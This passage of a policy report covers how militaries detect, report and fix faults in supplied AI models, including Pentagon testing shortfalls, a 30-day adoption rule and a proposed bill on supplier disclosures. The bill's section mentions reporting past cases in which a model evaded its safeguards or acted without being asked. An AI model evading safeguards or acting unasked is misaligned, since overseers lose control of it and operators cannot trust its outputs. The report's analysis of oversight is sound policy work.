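Britain has a broader rule on understanding, which covers decision-support software as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that the systems be designed to allow this. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI similarly call for applications that people can understand and trace.

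Both are less precise than the American Directive 3000.09 about what an operator should be able to see or do. The British principle covers more software than the directive but gives a tester less to check. Neither sets a deadline for a supplier to report a fault. A company has firm duties only if a buyer turns the principles into contract terms, such as a test that operators must pass before the buyer accepts the product.

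Allies that rent American models also face the risk that the US government may intervene. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the directive the US government issued in June 2026 to halt foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. An ally's contract with a company offers limited protection against such an order.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Wei and Shu suggest that allies could use different models as long as they agreed on common rules for logs, limits and human approval. Using different models would spread the risk of losing a supplier, but it would also make shared training harder, because an officer moving between allied headquarters might find a model with different weaknesses in each.

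### New models within 30 days

Most of the proposals above would add checks, but recent American policy has tried to remove them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and the June memorandum repeats the deadline.

A short deadline could speed up repair when a new model corrects an old one's faults, but it also applies to models that introduce more faults than they remove. Even if only four of the Pentagon's suppliers released a model every three months, testers would have 16 to test each year, about one every 23 days. Each new model could also make some of what operators had learned about the old one out of date.

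According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon does not have enough staff to test supplied models. Its Responsible AI Office began building a clearer testing process in spring 2026, then lost people to a resignation programme and a return-to-office order. The operational testing office, which Hegseth had cut by about half, dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. For now, it relies heavily on suppliers' own test results.

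Security approval is slow for a different reason. Officials examine a fixed version of a system, which can take 12 to 18 months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Kane and Chaudhry recommend provisional approval with continuous monitoring, plus a separate and independent test of whether the model does its job. Separating the two makes sense because a model can be safe to connect to a network and still be bad at recognising tanks. The security check can therefore be sped up without skipping the performance test.

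### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, deals with faults that a company discovers itself. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days.

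According to Vincent, companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights and training, and describe past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

The seven-day period starts when the company discovers that a problem is material, which may be long after it discovers the problem. If engineers notice odd behaviour on the 1st and lawyers decide on the 21st that it is material, the company could report it on the 28th and still comply. A deadline for that decision would close the gap, but it might produce many reports of harmless oddities.

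The reports would go to the Pentagon, but officials who know about a weakness don't always tell the people using the model. In 1991 the Army's Patriot office had the Israeli data for ten days before it warned crews, and its warning was too vague to use. The bill would help operators more if it also gave the Pentagon a deadline for sending them practical instructions, such as when to stop using a feature.

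The bill's $100 million threshold would exclude small companies but could also miss some important software. The Navy's contract with L3Harris for drone-boat autonomy, for instance, was worth nearly $20 million. Whether the bill would cover L3Harris depends on the company's other AI deals and on the bill's further conditions.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on 8 October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, the defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

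### Delays and costs

The rules and contract terms above affect different steps of fault response.

| Rule or contract term | Step it could shorten | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems | Notice | Operators' time and slower targeting |
| Company reports under the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Report | Staff to write the reports and staff to read them |
| Logs that cleared company engineers may see | Diagnose | Storage, and more people with access to secrets |
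| Provisional security approval | Test and authorise | A greater chance of letting a flaw on to the network |
| Adopting new models within 30 days | Test and authorise, and deliver | Less testing and more frequent retraining |
| A list of changed definitions with each update | Notice and retrain | A little of the engineers' time |
| A right to go back to an earlier version, or a second approved model | None, but operators can limit the damage while they wait | Extra licences, computers, tests and practice |

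A large supplier should be able to afford the reporting. To take invented figures, if a company employed ten people at $250,000 each to meet the bill's requirements, it would spend $2.5 million a year. That is 2.5 percent of a contract worth $100 million a year, but 12.5 percent of one worth $20 million a year. A threshold is therefore reasonable, and smaller suppliers would need a simpler form of reporting. The Pentagon would also need people who could understand the reports, and such people are already scarce.

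None of these rules sets a deadline for writing a correction, and only the supplier can write one for a rented model. A contract could set a deadline, perhaps with a lower fee for each day of delay. Suppliers could reasonably accept this for the map display or the code that merges reports. They would be more reluctant to accept it for the model itself, because they cannot know in advance whether retraining will remove a fault or what else it will change.

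Faster reporting would also do little to shorten the total wait if approval remained slow. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported security approvals taking less than six months. If a company would otherwise have waited 60 days to disclose a weakness, a seven-day limit would save 53 days, but operators might still wait six months or more for the replacement. They could, however, stop using the model for the affected task 53 days earlier if somebody told them about the weakness and which task it affected.
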